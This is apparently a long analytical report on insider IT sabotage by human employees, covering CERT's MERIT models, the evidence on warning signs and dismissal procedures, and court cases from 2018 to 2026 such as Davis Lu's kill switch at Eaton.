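CERT had planned to use the 2006 simulation in the classroom, and tested it in workshops that summer and autumn with managers from IT, personnel, legal and security departments. The managers found the notation confusing, and CERT replaced the simulation with a simpler diagram that had no numbers. That September, the team began to turn the simulation into the engine of a training game, *MERIT-Interactive*. By 2008 the team had a proof of concept and was looking for money to develop the game. *Insider Threat Models* (Collins, 2014) still included a version of the simulation, with audit quality and the dismissal settings among its variables.

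### When to dismiss

Two settings control dismissal in the 2006 model. The **termination threshold** is the level of perceived risk at which managers decide to fire the insider, and the **termination time** is how long they take to fire him after that. If either is too high, he keeps his authorised access while he prepares the sabotage. If the threshold is too low, Cappelli and colleagues warn, the company loses valuable employees "who just need a little intervention to solve their problems".

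The main run shows why the choice is hard. If the managers had dismissed the insider in week 22, he would not yet have begun his technical preparations. But they would have known only that he had been behaving badly for two weeks, and many employees do that and then settle down. Waiting for technical signs would have given the managers better grounds for dismissal, but he would have built up hidden access in the meantime.

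The simulation can't be used to find the best threshold, because the modellers designed its only employee to become dangerous. The managers therefore can't fire a harmless employee by mistake. Moore and colleagues added harmless employees to the 2013 model, in which each employee has a risk score. Some harmless employees score higher than some malicious ones, so a lower threshold catches more saboteurs but also implicates more innocent people.

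However, the 2013 threshold triggers an investigation and the 2006 threshold triggers a dismissal, so an employer can set them at different levels. It can reasonably check an employee's accounts over a slight concern, since the check takes little effort and may clear him, and dismiss only on much stronger evidence.

Auditing access takes time, though. In the 2006 version of the iAssemble story, the managers delay firing Ian so that they can audit his access, and he plants his backdoor while they are still finding and closing his old accounts. An employer that waits to audit until it wants to dismiss someone must either fire him while some access paths are still open or give him more time to open others.

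### Cutting access before giving notice

In their 2008 report, Moore and colleagues advise employers to disable all of a worker's access before telling him that he has lost his job. Evidence from real cases in *Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis*, by Flynn, Clark and colleagues, supports this advice. They examined 46 sabotage cases and could compare the start of the attack with the end of the insider's employment in 28 of them. Five attacks began before the last day, eight on that day and 15 afterwards. Because some attacks begin on the last day, disabling accounts even an hour after the dismissal meeting may be too late.

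The 15 later attacks show the limits of the same advice. Three began within two weeks of the insider's departure, but seven began 50 days or more after it. The simulated gap of about six weeks falls between these two groups. People who attack after seven weeks have evidently kept a way in or left behind something that works without one, and disabling their known accounts before the meeting would not have changed that. But a former employer often has weeks to find the remaining access paths, so it is worth continuing the search after the insider leaves.

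Cutting access first therefore works only if the employer has been tracking it all along, because years of missing records can't be reconstructed in a day. In the model, an employer with good tracking forgets access paths more slowly, and one that audits regularly discovers them faster, so few unknown paths remain on the day of the dismissal. Flynn and colleagues propose a four-part procedure. One part is a departure checklist that covers equipment, accounts, live connections, passwords, badges and telling coworkers. The others are a record of every account assigned to each employee, explicit approval and tracking of remote access, and monitoring of how insiders use their access.

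Flynn and colleagues called their evidence on effectiveness inconclusive and knew of no organisation that had tried the procedure. They could count attacks it might have stopped, but they had no comparable data on employers that already took these steps.

Demotion is harder to manage than dismissal because the employee stays and still needs some access. Moore and colleagues found that some organisations left demoted workers with all the privileges of their old jobs. They recommend working out what access the new position requires and removing the rest. They also advise telling the employee clearly what the new role is and that the organisation will monitor their work.

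They warn that an employer with poor records may find it is "too late to confidently demote or terminate" someone. The attack rule suggests that even if such an employer can't find every hidden path, it can still lower the damage potential by making and testing a fresh backup, out of the employee's reach, before saying anything to him.

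## Later tests of the pattern and its power to predict

CERT built its account of sabotage from a few dozen cases that all ended in an attack. Over the next 15 years, its researchers compared saboteurs with spies, collected more cases, worked out the order of events before attacks, and looked for measures that might have prevented them. This work mostly confirms that known saboteurs tended to have a grievance and to attack around the time they left their jobs. It is much weaker evidence that a manager could use the same signs to find a future saboteur among ordinary employees.

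### Saboteurs and spies

In 2006, Band and colleagues compared the 30 sabotage cases behind the MERIT model with nine espionage cases. A Defense Department research centre had selected the espionage cases because the spies used computers. Band and colleagues found six features in most cases of both kinds. The counts below leave out cases without enough information.

| Feature | Saboteurs | Spies |
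|---|---|---|
| Personal predispositions | All of about 18 | 9 of 9 |
| Stressful events beforehand | 29 of 30 | 6 of 9 |
| Worrying behaviour | 27 of 30 | 9 of 9 |
| Technical signs that the employer missed | 27 of 28 | 8 of 8 |
| Rule violations that the employer ignored or missed | 23 of 27 | 9 of 9 |
| Weak physical or electronic access controls | 28 of 30 | 8 of 8 |

The team concluded that the two crimes are "variations on the same aberrant behavior". Elsewhere in the report they deny that the crimes are identical or that similar people commit them, which fits their evidence better.

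Saboteurs usually attacked once, often through an access path that the employer had forgotten or never knew about. The spies committed their crimes over much longer periods, mostly using access that their employers had given them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow for more than 15 years. He often searched the bureau's case system for his own name to find out whether anyone suspected him. The system recorded every search, but nobody read the records until he came under suspicion.

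Money and outside influence also mattered more in espionage than in sabotage. Three of the spies had no known stressful event before they began spying, and Band and colleagues suggest that foreign contacts or payments may have influenced these three more than the other spies. Only one saboteur was known to have had active help from outsiders.

These differences affect what closer monitoring can achieve. Employers who became suspicious of a spy and increased their monitoring usually caught the person still stealing. By the time employers demoted or dismissed a saboteur, he had often already set up hidden access, and most employers learned of the attack from the damage.

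The six shared features are less informative than their high counts suggest. Every agent who used the FBI's case system worked under the same lax checks as Hanssen, and very few of them became spies. Weak access controls help explain how he spied undetected for so long, but they do not distinguish him from his colleagues. Stress and rule-breaking may not distinguish offenders from loyal employees either, since Band and colleagues did not examine any loyal employees.

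They also say they developed the two models independently, so that neither would influence the other. But they had largely finished the sabotage model before the espionage group formed, and CERT staff worked on both. People who have just spent months on one explanation are likely to notice what fits it in the next set of files.

### The 2008 reports and the growing case collection

The last reports of the Insider Threat Study came out in 2008. Of the 36 incidents in Kowalski and colleagues' report on the government sector, nine were sabotage and three combined sabotage with theft of information.

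Revenge was closely linked to sabotage in their results. Nine of the insiders in the government report acted out of revenge. Six of them committed sabotage, two combined it with theft, and one only stole information. Everyone who acted for money committed fraud. This division by motive is clearer than any in the 2005 report, but it is partly true by definition, because the researchers had classified incidents as fraud or sabotage by the insider's goal.

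The 2008 findings are also a poor test of the earlier ones, because they come from the same pool of 149 incidents. The network administrator who framed his supervisor with a logic bomb appears in both the 2005 and the 2008 government reports. Of the project's 52 incidents at information technology and telecommunications companies, 30 involved sabotage, and about 31 of the original 49 victims were in that sector, so the researchers were probably describing many of the same saboteurs.

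Old cases remained prominent in CERT's later work. The sabotage chapter of *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* (2012), by Dawn Cappelli, Andrew Moore and Randall Trzeciak, opens with the destroyed cancer research and a $10 million loss that led to layoffs. Both match cases from the original 49. The book's overview repeats the 2005 conclusion that malicious insiders have no demographic profile.

CERT's collection of incidents grew quickly. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Overview* (2017), course materials from the Carnegie Mellon centre that houses CERT, puts it at more than 1,600. A breakdown by type lists 156 cases of sabotage alone and 17 that combined sabotage with fraud or theft. The profile of the saboteurs agrees with the 2005 report. More than 90% were men, and two thirds were between 21 and 40. Typically, they had lost their jobs or were about to, and they attacked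 remotely and outside normal hours.

By 2021 the collection had passed 3,000 incidents. The guide that Carnegie Mellon University published that year lists the most common methods of sabotage:

| Method | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Modifying critical data | 135 |
| Deleting critical data | 91 |
| Denial of service (making a system unavailable) | 79 |
| Inserting malicious code | 42 |
| Social engineering (deceiving people to get access or information) | 35 |

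Insiders modify data much more often than they delete it, although most of the best-known cases involve deleted files. An employer may take longer to notice altered data than missing data, and may copy the errors into its backups in the meantime. A firm that has prepared only for deletion could then restore a backup that contains the same false records.

The guide's figures on motives and stress are harder to use because they combine all types of incident. The most common stressors were termination (375 incidents), resignation (245) and a change of position within the organisation (55). Coders recorded disgruntlement in only 57 incidents. This is consistent with the earlier finding that most saboteurs were angry, because the incidents also include fraud and theft, whose perpetrators often have no complaint against their employer.

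With 3,000 cases, random variation is a smaller problem than it was with 49, but the selection of cases is no better. The 2021 collection consists of incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found him liable. In a 2017 survey of 510 respondents, reproduced by the Software Engineering Institute, organisations handled 76% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. The most common reason respondents gave for not taking legal action over a cybercrime was that they could not identify the culprit (44%). Adding more convictions to the database will not show whether those unidentified people were as openly angry as the convicted ones.

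### Timelines of the attacks

The MERIT models assume that quarrels come first, then secret preparation, then the attack weeks later. William Claycomb and others at CERT set out to check such sequences against real dates. They published preliminary observations in *Chronological Examination of Insider Threat Sabotage* (Claycomb, Huth et al., 2012) and further results in *Identifying indicators of insider threats* (Claycomb, Huth et al., 2013).

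For each case, the researchers arranged the known events in order and marked key points, such as when the insider began to plan the attack. The most important was "zero hour", when the organisation first suffered damage. They then looked for earlier malicious acts that made the attack possible without causing immediate harm, measured the time between the key points, and searched for events common to many cases.

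In the attack on Omega Engineering, for example, zero hour was the crash on 31 July 1996, and the earliest known malicious act was the test of the deletion code dated 21 February. Omega therefore had 161 days to find the code. By contrast, the graphic artist who defaced his company's website on the day his employer threatened to suspend him left almost no time for detection.

Most cases were closer to the graphic artist's. In nearly 71% of cases, Claycomb and colleagues found either no observable malicious act before the attack or one that came less than a day before it. In the other 29% or so, the employer had a day or more between the first such act and the damage. That share is close to the 27% of insiders in the 2005 report who took technical steps to prepare. In the main MERIT simulation, by contrast, technical warning signs appear about 14 weeks before the attack.

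This is a serious problem for any defence that waits for suspicious activity on the computers. A security team that reviews its alerts once a week will usually be too late. Tested backups and closed accounts don't depend on advance warning, so they would help in both the quick and slow cases.

The earlier events in the timelines were mostly behavioural, such as conflicts at work, which supports CERT's belief that interpersonal problems tend to come before technical ones. But the records may exaggerate this pattern. Colleagues can remember a shouting match for years, whereas many companies delete their computer logs after a few months or never keep them, so technical acts from long before the attack are more likely to be missing from the file.

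The order of events is also weak evidence of how useful the early signs are. A manager who sees a quarrel six months before an attack has plenty of time to act but no reason to expect sabotage. The technical signs had a similar weakness. Nearly a third of them involved installing software, which administrators do all the time, so an alert for every installation would mostly flag routine work.

### Four patterns and 46 cases

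In 2013, Flynn and colleagues described four "patterns" for employers, meaning reusable solutions to recurring problems, and checked whether real attacks had the features that each solution addresses. Four people used a common guidebook to code 46 sabotage cases from court documents, news stories and investigators' notes.

| Pattern | What the employer does | Cases that fit | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
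| Constrain and monitor remote work outside normal hours | Blocks or watches remote logins at unusual times for that employee | 9 of 17 (53%) | $182,000 |
| Increase monitoring within a time window of a negative workplace event | Watches more closely around a dismissal or resignation | 57% began within 60 days of the event | $18,500 |
| Monitor for insiders' machines using co-workers' accounts remotely | Accepts a remote login only from a machine registered to the account's owner | 2 of 4 | $191,000 |
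| Eliminate potential methods of access after termination | Closes every account, connection and other way in | 17 of 27 (63%) | $216,000 |

In the first row, the place and time of the attack were both clear enough to classify in 17 cases, and nine of those attacks were remote and outside the insider's usual hours. Flynn and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an employee who gets no bonus, goes drinking with coworkers and deletes critical data from home at 2 a.m. If his employer blocks remote logins between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., he cannot do it that night. They acknowledge that an angry employee can wait until access is available again. Some will do so and others will have calmed down by then, but the data don't show how many.

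The researchers also wanted to know when extra monitoring would be most useful, but they had the exact time of the attack in only seven cases. Four of those attacks began between 6 p.m. and midnight, which is too few to justify a night shift for the security team.

For the second pattern, they considered only dismissals and resignations, although its name covers any negative event at work. They write that most attacks with known dates happened on the day the job ended, but by their own counts only eight of 28 did, which made it the most common day but not a majority. For resignations, they had only three dates of notice, and the attacks came 0, 3 and 203 days later.

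The third pattern addresses remote logins with a coworker's username and password, which an employer has little reason to suspect because the username is familiar. The proposed solution is to record the hardware address of each employee's machine and refuse remote logins to that employee's account from any other machine. This is cheap and mostly automatic, but an insider can fake the address. Only four of the attacks involved such a login, and two of those came from a machine that did not belong to the coworker, so the measure would have applied to about 4% of all the cases.

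Attacks near a dismissal or resignation cost only $18,500 on average, compared with $278,000 for all the sabotage cases. Perhaps people who lash out immediately do less damage than people who prepare. But one very expensive case can greatly change the average of a small sample, and Flynn and colleagues do not explain the gap. They warn that some of their measures could cost an employer more than sabotage does.

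For all four patterns, Flynn and colleagues counted attacks that a measure might have affected, but did not test whether the measure worked. The 53% figure for remote attacks outside normal hours also doesn't show whether a late login is a warning sign. Administrators often work from home at night because that is when they can take systems offline, and an employer cannot judge a late login without knowing how much harmless work happens at those times.

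Flynn and colleagues also report that their coding had not reached an acceptable level of inter-rater reliability, which measures how consistently different people reach the same conclusion from the same file. For example, one coder might decide that an attack happened during working hours and another that it did not. They cite 0.80 as an acceptable score in most situations. Their questions were mostly about dates and logins, and coders would probably find it even harder to agree on whether someone had an unmet expectation or a personality problem.

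### The missing comparison group

To find out whether the warning signs predict sabotage, researchers would need to compare saboteurs with people who had similar jobs and disappointments but never attacked. Flynn and colleagues show how a comparison can change the interpretation of a finding. About 30% of the saboteurs in CERT's database had an arrest record, but a 2011 study found that 30% of all American adults had been arrested by age 23. Flynn and colleagues conclude that the sabotage data do not support checking arrest records before hiring or promoting someone.

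Seven years earlier, Band and colleagues had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from a similar set of cases. They thought the insiders' history of breaking rules was a reason to expand background checks, but they had no figure for how common such a history was among ordinary people.

Even the corrected comparison is rough. Almost all the saboteurs were men, and their average age in the 2005 report was 32. Men are arrested more often than women, and the share of people with a record rises with age, so a group of similar age and sex from the general population would probably have a rate above 30%. But many employers already reject applicants with a record, so the saboteurs' coworkers may have had a lower rate. Employers need a comparison with those coworkers, but Flynn et al. had no data on them.

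Other signs could be just as ordinary. The 2017 course materials from the Software Engineering Institute list financial problems, bragging, poor attendance and conflict with a supervisor among the precursors of sabotage. A large company will have hundreds of employees who fit one of these descriptions. The same materials mention much stranger conduct, such as refusing to swipe a badge, demanding subordinates' passwords or turning on remote access on a coworker's computer. Harmless employees presumably do these things less often, which would make these acts better warning signs even if few saboteurs commit them. But the materials include no figures on how often harmless employees show any of these signs.

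Band and colleagues recognised the problem at the start. They called it "vital" to include people with risk factors who had not broken any rules, and proposed checking the personnel files of a general workforce against a list of warning signs. In 2013, Flynn and colleagues still described baseline data as a subject for future study.

### One warning sign among 100,000 employees

Even a sign that is much more common among saboteurs can be a poor way to find one, because saboteurs are so rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 employees, five of whom will commit sabotage. If 80% of the future saboteurs show a warning sign and only 5% of the other employees do, then four future saboteurs and about 5,000 other employees will show it.

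The sign flags 0.80 × 5 = 4 of the saboteurs and 0.05 × 99,995 ≈ 5,000 people who will never attack. Of these roughly 5,004 alarms, about one in 1,250 is right.

The 80% comes from the share of saboteurs in the 2005 report who had drawn attention for their behaviour. The other numbers are assumptions, and the 5% is probably too low, because the behaviour included lateness and arguments. If 20% of harmless employees behaved that way, the company would have about 20,000 false alarms.

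The sign still raises the chance that a particular employee is a future saboteur 16-fold, from one in 20,000 to one in 1,250. The employer could reasonably use it to decide whose accounts to review first, since the review takes little time and does no harm to an innocent person. Dismissing everyone who shows the sign would be unreasonable, because 5,000 people would lose their jobs to remove four saboteurs, and the fifth, who had shown no sign, would still be employed.

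The company would get better results if it required a second sign before raising an alarm, or if it looked only at employees able to do serious damage. The table assumes that the second sign has the same 80% and 5% rates as the first and is unrelated to it within each group. It also assumes that the company has 2,000 administrators, including four of the five future saboteurs.

| Who the company checks, and for what | Saboteurs found (expected) | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
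|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, one sign | 4.0 | 5,000 | 1 in 1,250 |
| All staff, two signs | 3.2 | 250 | 1 in 79 |
| Administrators, one sign | 3.2 | 100 | 1 in 32 |
| Administrators, two signs | 2.6 | 5 | 1 in 3 |

The low number of false alarms in the last row depends heavily on the signs being unrelated, and in real life they often occur together. An employee going through a divorce may be late, short-tempered and behind with his work, all for the same harmless reason. If half of the harmless administrators with the first sign also had the second, there would be 50 false alarms instead of five, and about one alarm in 20 would be right. The stricter rule also misses nearly half of the five saboteurs.

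Looking only at administrators is the safer improvement because it does not require judging anyone's character. An employer can also find out who has privileged access much more easily than who is angry.

### Targeted monitoring and combined signs

CERT's researchers did not suggest treating everyone with a warning sign as a suspect. Band and colleagues reject general psychological testing of job applicants, partly because nobody knows how well it works, and expect many false positives even if employers test only people in sensitive jobs. Many of the spies they studied had passed extensive screening before they were hired, and Hanssen began spying three years after his background investigation.

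They proposed focusing on cases where several risks coincided. An employer would apply strong access controls and limited monitoring to everyone, and add closer checks when an employee behaved worryingly after a stressful event. They also wanted to combine personal, organisational and technical signs in a single checklist. Someone who scored highly might receive a visit from an employee assistance officer, a review of his computer access or, in a serious case, a psychological evaluation.

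The proposal is a sensible way to use weak evidence, as long as the first response is mild. Its later steps are riskier, because a psychological evaluation that follows a quarrel with a supervisor may feel like a punishment. If 250 harmless employees are evaluated for every three saboteurs, the company may increase the number of angry employees who pose a risk.

They also described how to test the checklist. An organisation would use it to handle cases in one group of employees and use its usual methods in another. Researchers could then compare how often each approach revealed a problem and how often the response helped. Sabotage itself would still be hard to measure, because with five saboteurs per 100,000 employees, even a very large company might have none during the study. Researchers could measure more common outcomes, such as serious rule violations, but a method that reduces those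 might have little effect on sabotage.

Combining signs also means combining files that different departments keep for different reasons. European data protection law can restrict this, according to the 2021 guide from Carnegie Mellon University. Employers generally must collect personal data for a stated purpose and hold no more than they need. So if human resources keeps sick leave records for payroll, a security team may not be able to use them in a risk score.

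The same guide claims less for prevention than CERT's early reports did. It advises employers to decide how much risk they can accept and to prepare to keep operating during an attack, since "not all insiders can be stopped". This is good advice for sabotage whether or not anyone finds a reliable warning sign.

### The critical path and the treatment of staff

The psychologist Eric Shaw put more weight on how employers respond. Band and colleagues summarise his "critical pathway", which he developed from ten detailed case studies. It runs from predispositions through stress and bad behaviour to a management response that is too weak or makes things worse, and closely resembles a sequence his team had earlier drawn from a study of spies. Like MERIT, it is based on cases that ended in an attack, so it cannot show how many people start along the path and never attack.

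Shaw's cases suggest that employers often have time to act before an attack. In nine cases of disgruntlement, the signs appeared between 1 and 48 months beforehand. The period in which the company needed to intervene lasted from 12 days to 19 months. These ranges are too wide for a manager to estimate when an attack might come, but even 12 days is enough to review someone's access and test a backup.

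Researchers have few saboteurs to study, but they can study **organisational justice**, or how fairly employees think their employer treats them, in an ordinary workforce. Unfair treatment and the wish for revenge are common enough to study this way, as Dupre and Barling did. Band and colleagues suggest that researchers could examine many of the same risk factors in such employees without waiting for an attack.

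If Dupre and Barling are right that fear of the consequences usually holds people back, resentment alone is a very weak predictor, and researchers should pay more attention to what restrains people. A weaker fear of consequences may help explain why so many attacks follow a dismissal, since someone who has already lost his job has less to fear from his employer. He could still go to prison, but he may not be thinking that far ahead.

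In a 2016 study of "positive deterrence", CERT directly examined how employers treat staff. Positive deterrence means giving people reasons to support their employer as well as reasons to fear getting caught. According to the 2021 guide from Carnegie Mellon University, the researchers looked at how the frequency of insider incidents was related to job engagement, connectedness at work and perceived organisational support, which is employees' belief that the organisation values them and cares about their wellbeing. The guide reports a negative correlation between perceived support and insider misbehaviour.

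This evidence is more useful than another collection of attacks because it compares organisations with more and less misbehaviour. But a correlation cannot show that support prevented misbehaviour. Incidents may lead managers to impose stricter rules, which make employees feel less supported. Bad management may also cause both poor support and poor security. And since insider misbehaviour covers far more than sabotage, the effect of support on sabotage could be larger, smaller or absent.

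*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* argues more broadly for attending to people before technology, on the grounds that human behaviour caused most failures to prevent or detect insider incidents. The database expert whose complaints produced no result is one example. This does not mean that managers can recognise a future saboteur, but fair treatment does not require them to. An employer can investigate complaints properly and explain demotions honestly for the 5,000 harmless employees in the example as well as the four dangerous ones, without first suspecting any of them.

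## Sabotage prosecutions from 2018 to 2026

When the Insider Threat Study collected its cases, most employers ran their own servers. Many now rent computers from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft and manage them over the internet. Prosecutions since 2018 show that technical workers still attack employers who have demoted or dismissed them, often through a forgotten login.

These prosecutions cannot show how common sabotage is. Most of the information comes from the US Justice Department, which mainly announces cases it has won and has little reason to publicise small ones. Recent cases can also reflect security practices from several years earlier, because the courts are slow. Two of the cases below led to sentences in 2025 and 2026 for attacks in 2019 and 2021.

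### Davis Lu at Eaton

Eaton, a multinational power management company, hired Davis Lu as a software developer in November 2007. In 2018 the company reorganised, and Lu lost some of his responsibilities and system access. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025), he then began sabotaging Eaton. By 4 August 2019 he had put code on its network that crashed servers and stopped people from logging in.

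Lu crashed the servers with "infinite loops". A Java program can split its work into threads, each of which uses some of the server's capacity. Lu's code kept starting new threads without properly ending the old ones, until the server hung or crashed. He also deleted coworkers' profile files. He named one program "Hakai", Japanese for "destruction", and used the name "HunShui", which prosecutors translate from Chinese as "sleep" or "lethargy".

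Lu's most damaging program was a kill switch, a logic bomb that would go off if Eaton disabled his account. He called it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Active Directory is Microsoft software that many companies use to store employees' accounts. When Eaton disabled his account on 9 September 2019, the program locked out thousands of users around the world.

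The US Department of Justice's announcements differ on what else happened that day. According to the first, Eaton put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop, but according to *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, Eaton dismissed him. Both give October 2019 as the end of his employment, which fits leave better than dismissal. The kill switch would have worked the same way in either case because it depended only on his account.

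On the day Eaton asked for the laptop, Lu deleted encrypted data and ran a command to make it unrecoverable. His search history showed that he had looked up how to gain higher privileges, hide running programs and delete files quickly.

Lu was still easy to identify. The security writer Cluley (2025) reports in *Man found guilty of planting infinite loop logic bomb on ex-employer's system* that investigators found the code on a development server that only Lu could access, and that his own account had run it on Eaton's live systems. Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 report tried to hide their identity or their actions. That is hard to do with a kill switch that checks the saboteur's own account, because the account links him to the code.

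Lu admitted responsibility to federal investigators on 7 October 2019, but pleaded not guilty after his arrest. *Kill-Switch Malware* (The Hacker News, 2025) dates the arrest to April 2021. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and his lawyers said they would appeal. In August, Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, with restitution to be decided later. Prosecutors put Eaton's loss at hundreds of thousands of dollars; according to ZME Science, the defence put it below $5,000.

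### How well Lu fits the MERIT sequence

| Step in MERIT | What happened at Eaton | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Lu had more than ten years of established duties and access | An inference from his length of service |
| Precipitating event | The 2018 reorganisation reduced both | Court documents and trial evidence |
| Behavioural precursors | None in the Justice Department's announcements | Missing |
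| Technical precursors | He planted code by 4 August 2019 and researched how to hide programs | Trial evidence |
| Dismissal | Eaton removed him from his work on 9 September 2019 | Firm on the date, unclear on whether it was leave or dismissal |
| Damage | Servers crashed by August, and the lockout followed in September | Trial evidence |

The reorganisation is almost a textbook precipitating event, since it took both status and access from a long-serving technical worker. Lu's expectations of Eaton are less certain. Cluley writes that Lu was worried the company would no longer want to employ him, which would explain why he built something that stayed harmless for as long as he kept his job. The kill switch looks more like revenge prepared in advance than a threat, because a threat works only if the employer knows about it, and prosecutors do not mention any warning.

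Lu's code was crashing servers at least five weeks before Eaton removed him, whereas the insider in the main MERIT simulation does no damage until after his dismissal. Eaton may have had much longer than five weeks to find the cause, because prosecutors say the sabotage began in 2018, though the earliest date they give for any of the code is August 2019.

Lu's case cannot be used to test CERT's view that conflicts with people at work come before problems on the computers, because it is unclear whether Lu quarrelled with anyone there. Prosecutors had to prove that he wrote and ran the code, and evidence of how he treated colleagues would have added little to that.

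Lu's kill switch also complicates the advice to disable a worker's access before telling him that he has lost his job, because disabling Lu's account at Eaton caused the damage. The advice is still sound, since the alternative was to leave a saboteur with a working login. But an employer should first search its live systems for code that depends on the person's account. It could also disable the account briefly while the employee is on holiday and other staff are ready to fix whatever breaks. This would also reveal any ordinary scheduled jobs that run under the account and would fail when it closes.

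At Eaton, only one employee could access a development server, and he could run code on the live systems from his own account. A second person's review might have stopped the code earlier.

### Other prosecutions

The five cases below involve similar technical access but a wider range of motives.

| Insider and role | Apparent trigger | Way in | Time since leaving | Damage | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
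| Maxwell Schultz, contract IT worker | Dismissal | Another contractor's login | Shortly after | About 2,500 passwords reset, $862,000 lost | Two years |
| Kandula Nagaraju, member of a test systems team at NCS | Dismissal | Administrator login that still worked | About four months | 180 virtual servers deleted, S$918,000 lost | Two years and eight months |
| Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, employees of a federal contractor | Dismissal | Unauthorised access straight after the meeting | None | About 96 databases deleted | Convicted in 2026, with a sentencing hearing listed for 16 December |
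| Sudhish Ramesh, Cisco engineer | Unexplained, after he resigned | His cloud access key | About five months | 456 virtual machines deleted, $2.4 million lost | Two years |
| David Tinley, contract programmer at Siemens | Apparently the wish for repeat work | Spreadsheets he had written | Still working there | Repeated malfunctions | Six months and a $7,500 fine |

Schultz is the clearest example of revenge. His company dismissed him on 14 May 2021. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer's network in retaliation* (2026), he regained access to its network soon afterwards by impersonating another contractor to obtain a login, then ran a script that reset passwords and locked thousands of people across the country out of their computers. He admitted he did it because he was upset about being fired. The department announced his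 sentence in May 2026, which includes $862,516.74 in restitution.

The company had presumably closed Schultz's own account, since he used a contractor's. His method resembles that of the retail engineer who persuaded an IT department to activate a token for a nonexistent employee. Whoever issues passwords needs a way to check who is asking, such as calling back on the number in the personnel records. Schultz also cleared several system logs, and investigators at first looked into the contractor.

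NCS, an IT company in Singapore, fired Nagaraju in October 2022 for poor performance, and he left in mid-November. The Australian publication Information Age reports that he was "confused and upset" because he thought he had contributed well. In MERIT's terms, he had an unmet expectation about how the company would judge his work.

He had been one of 20 people who managed the servers on which NCS tested new software. He got back into that system six times in January 2023 from India, once in February after returning to Singapore for a new job, and 13 times in March. ITPro's *A disgruntled ex-employee at a Singaporean IT firm caused carnage* reports that he wrote and tested scripts in the first two months, then ran one that deleted the servers one at a time.

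Nagaraju's 20 unauthorised logins over three months gave NCS chances to detect him, but only if someone was checking for such logins. In most of the sabotage cases that Claycomb and colleagues put in chronological order, the employer had less than a day's warning or none. NCS discovered the intrusion the day after the deletion. In November, it could have prevented the attack by closing the login or changing its password.

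### The Akhter brothers

The twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. The company dismissed both men in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. According to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (2026), they then blocked changes to the databases, deleted about 96 of them over several hours and destroyed evidence.

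The timing closely fits the pattern. In the cases that Flynn and colleagues could date, attacks were most common on the last day of employment. If the company had cut off both brothers' access before the meeting began, it would probably have kept its databases.

Disappointment at work explains much less of how the brothers misused their access before they were dismissed. On 1 February Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint through a federal employment discrimination website that their company maintained. Sohaib looked it up, and it was then used to get into that person's email. The indictment also alleges that Muneeb transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords to a computer he controlled and used stolen logins to enrich himself.

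Both had also pleaded guilty in 2015 to the same kind of crime, conspiring to commit wire fraud and to access computers without authorisation, including a government computer. A judge sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years. Flynn and colleagues' data did not support checking arrest records before hiring, but their figure covered arrests of any kind. A conviction for conspiring to break into a government computer is much more specific, and an employer that hosts government databases has good reason to check for one.

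Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud on 15 April 2026. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, illegal possession of a firearm and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The court set his sentencing for 9 September. The US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a case page last updated in July, lists only a sentencing hearing on 16 December and does not specify which brother it is for.

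### Attacks without a known grievance

Ramesh worked on a platform team at Cisco, the networking company, and resigned in April 2018. His work gave him access to the Amazon servers that ran Webex Teams, Cisco's video meeting and messaging service. On 24 September he used his Amazon access key to delete 456 virtual machines, according to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*. More than 16,000 Webex Teams accounts went down for up to two weeks.

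According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Cisco Engineer Gets Two Years for $2.4M WebEx Attack*, the court documents do not explain why Ramesh did it. He admitted to the US Department of Justice that he had acted recklessly, which is less than admitting he intended the damage. If he did not mean to harm Cisco, his case is not sabotage as Keeney and colleagues defined it. The technical half of MERIT fits his case well, because he kept an access path that Cisco had failed to close, but the half on disgruntlement cannot be applied without a known motive.

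Tinley's case fits the pattern less closely. He had worked for a Siemens office in Pennsylvania for about ten years and built the automated spreadsheets the office used to manage orders for electrical equipment. According to the US Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), he put logic bombs in his programs from about 2014 to May 2016 to make them malfunction after a certain date. Each time they did, Siemens called him in to fix them, not knowing the cause.

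The Next Web's *Siemens contractor pleads guilty to planting 'logic bomb' in spreadsheet software* (2019) describes Tinley's logic bomb as an attempt to get extra work. His defence said he was trying to protect his program. Neither motive is revenge, and Tinley needed Siemens to keep employing him. Keeney and colleagues would probably have excluded his case as financially motivated, even though he was charged with intentional damage and used a logic bomb.

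A manager watching for anger would have seen Tinley as a helpful contractor who always came when the spreadsheets broke. SecurityWeek reports that Siemens found the code only in May 2016, when Tinley was out of town and had to give staff his password so they could fix the problem themselves. Siemens could have found it much earlier by requiring that at least one of its own employees be able to open and read the programs. The same rule would have helped against the lead developer who kept the only copy of his organisation's source code, although that man was angry and Tinley apparently was not.

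### What cloud administration changes

Only three of these attacks, including Ramesh's, were clearly on the cloud, so the cases provide less evidence about it than their number suggests. Lu attacked Eaton's internal network, Tinley tampered with spreadsheets, and the Akhters' employer hosted its clients' data itself.

One saboteur, Deepanshu Kher, worked for a consulting firm that a company in Carlsbad, California, had hired to help it move to Microsoft's online office software. He deleted more than 1,200 of the company's 1,500 user accounts, according to the US Department of Justice's *IT Contractor Sentenced to Two Years for Deleting Carlsbad Company's Microsoft User Accounts* (2021). The other saboteur, Ezekiel Potter, was a senior IT support specialist who left an American school district in April 2023 and kept credentials that still worked.

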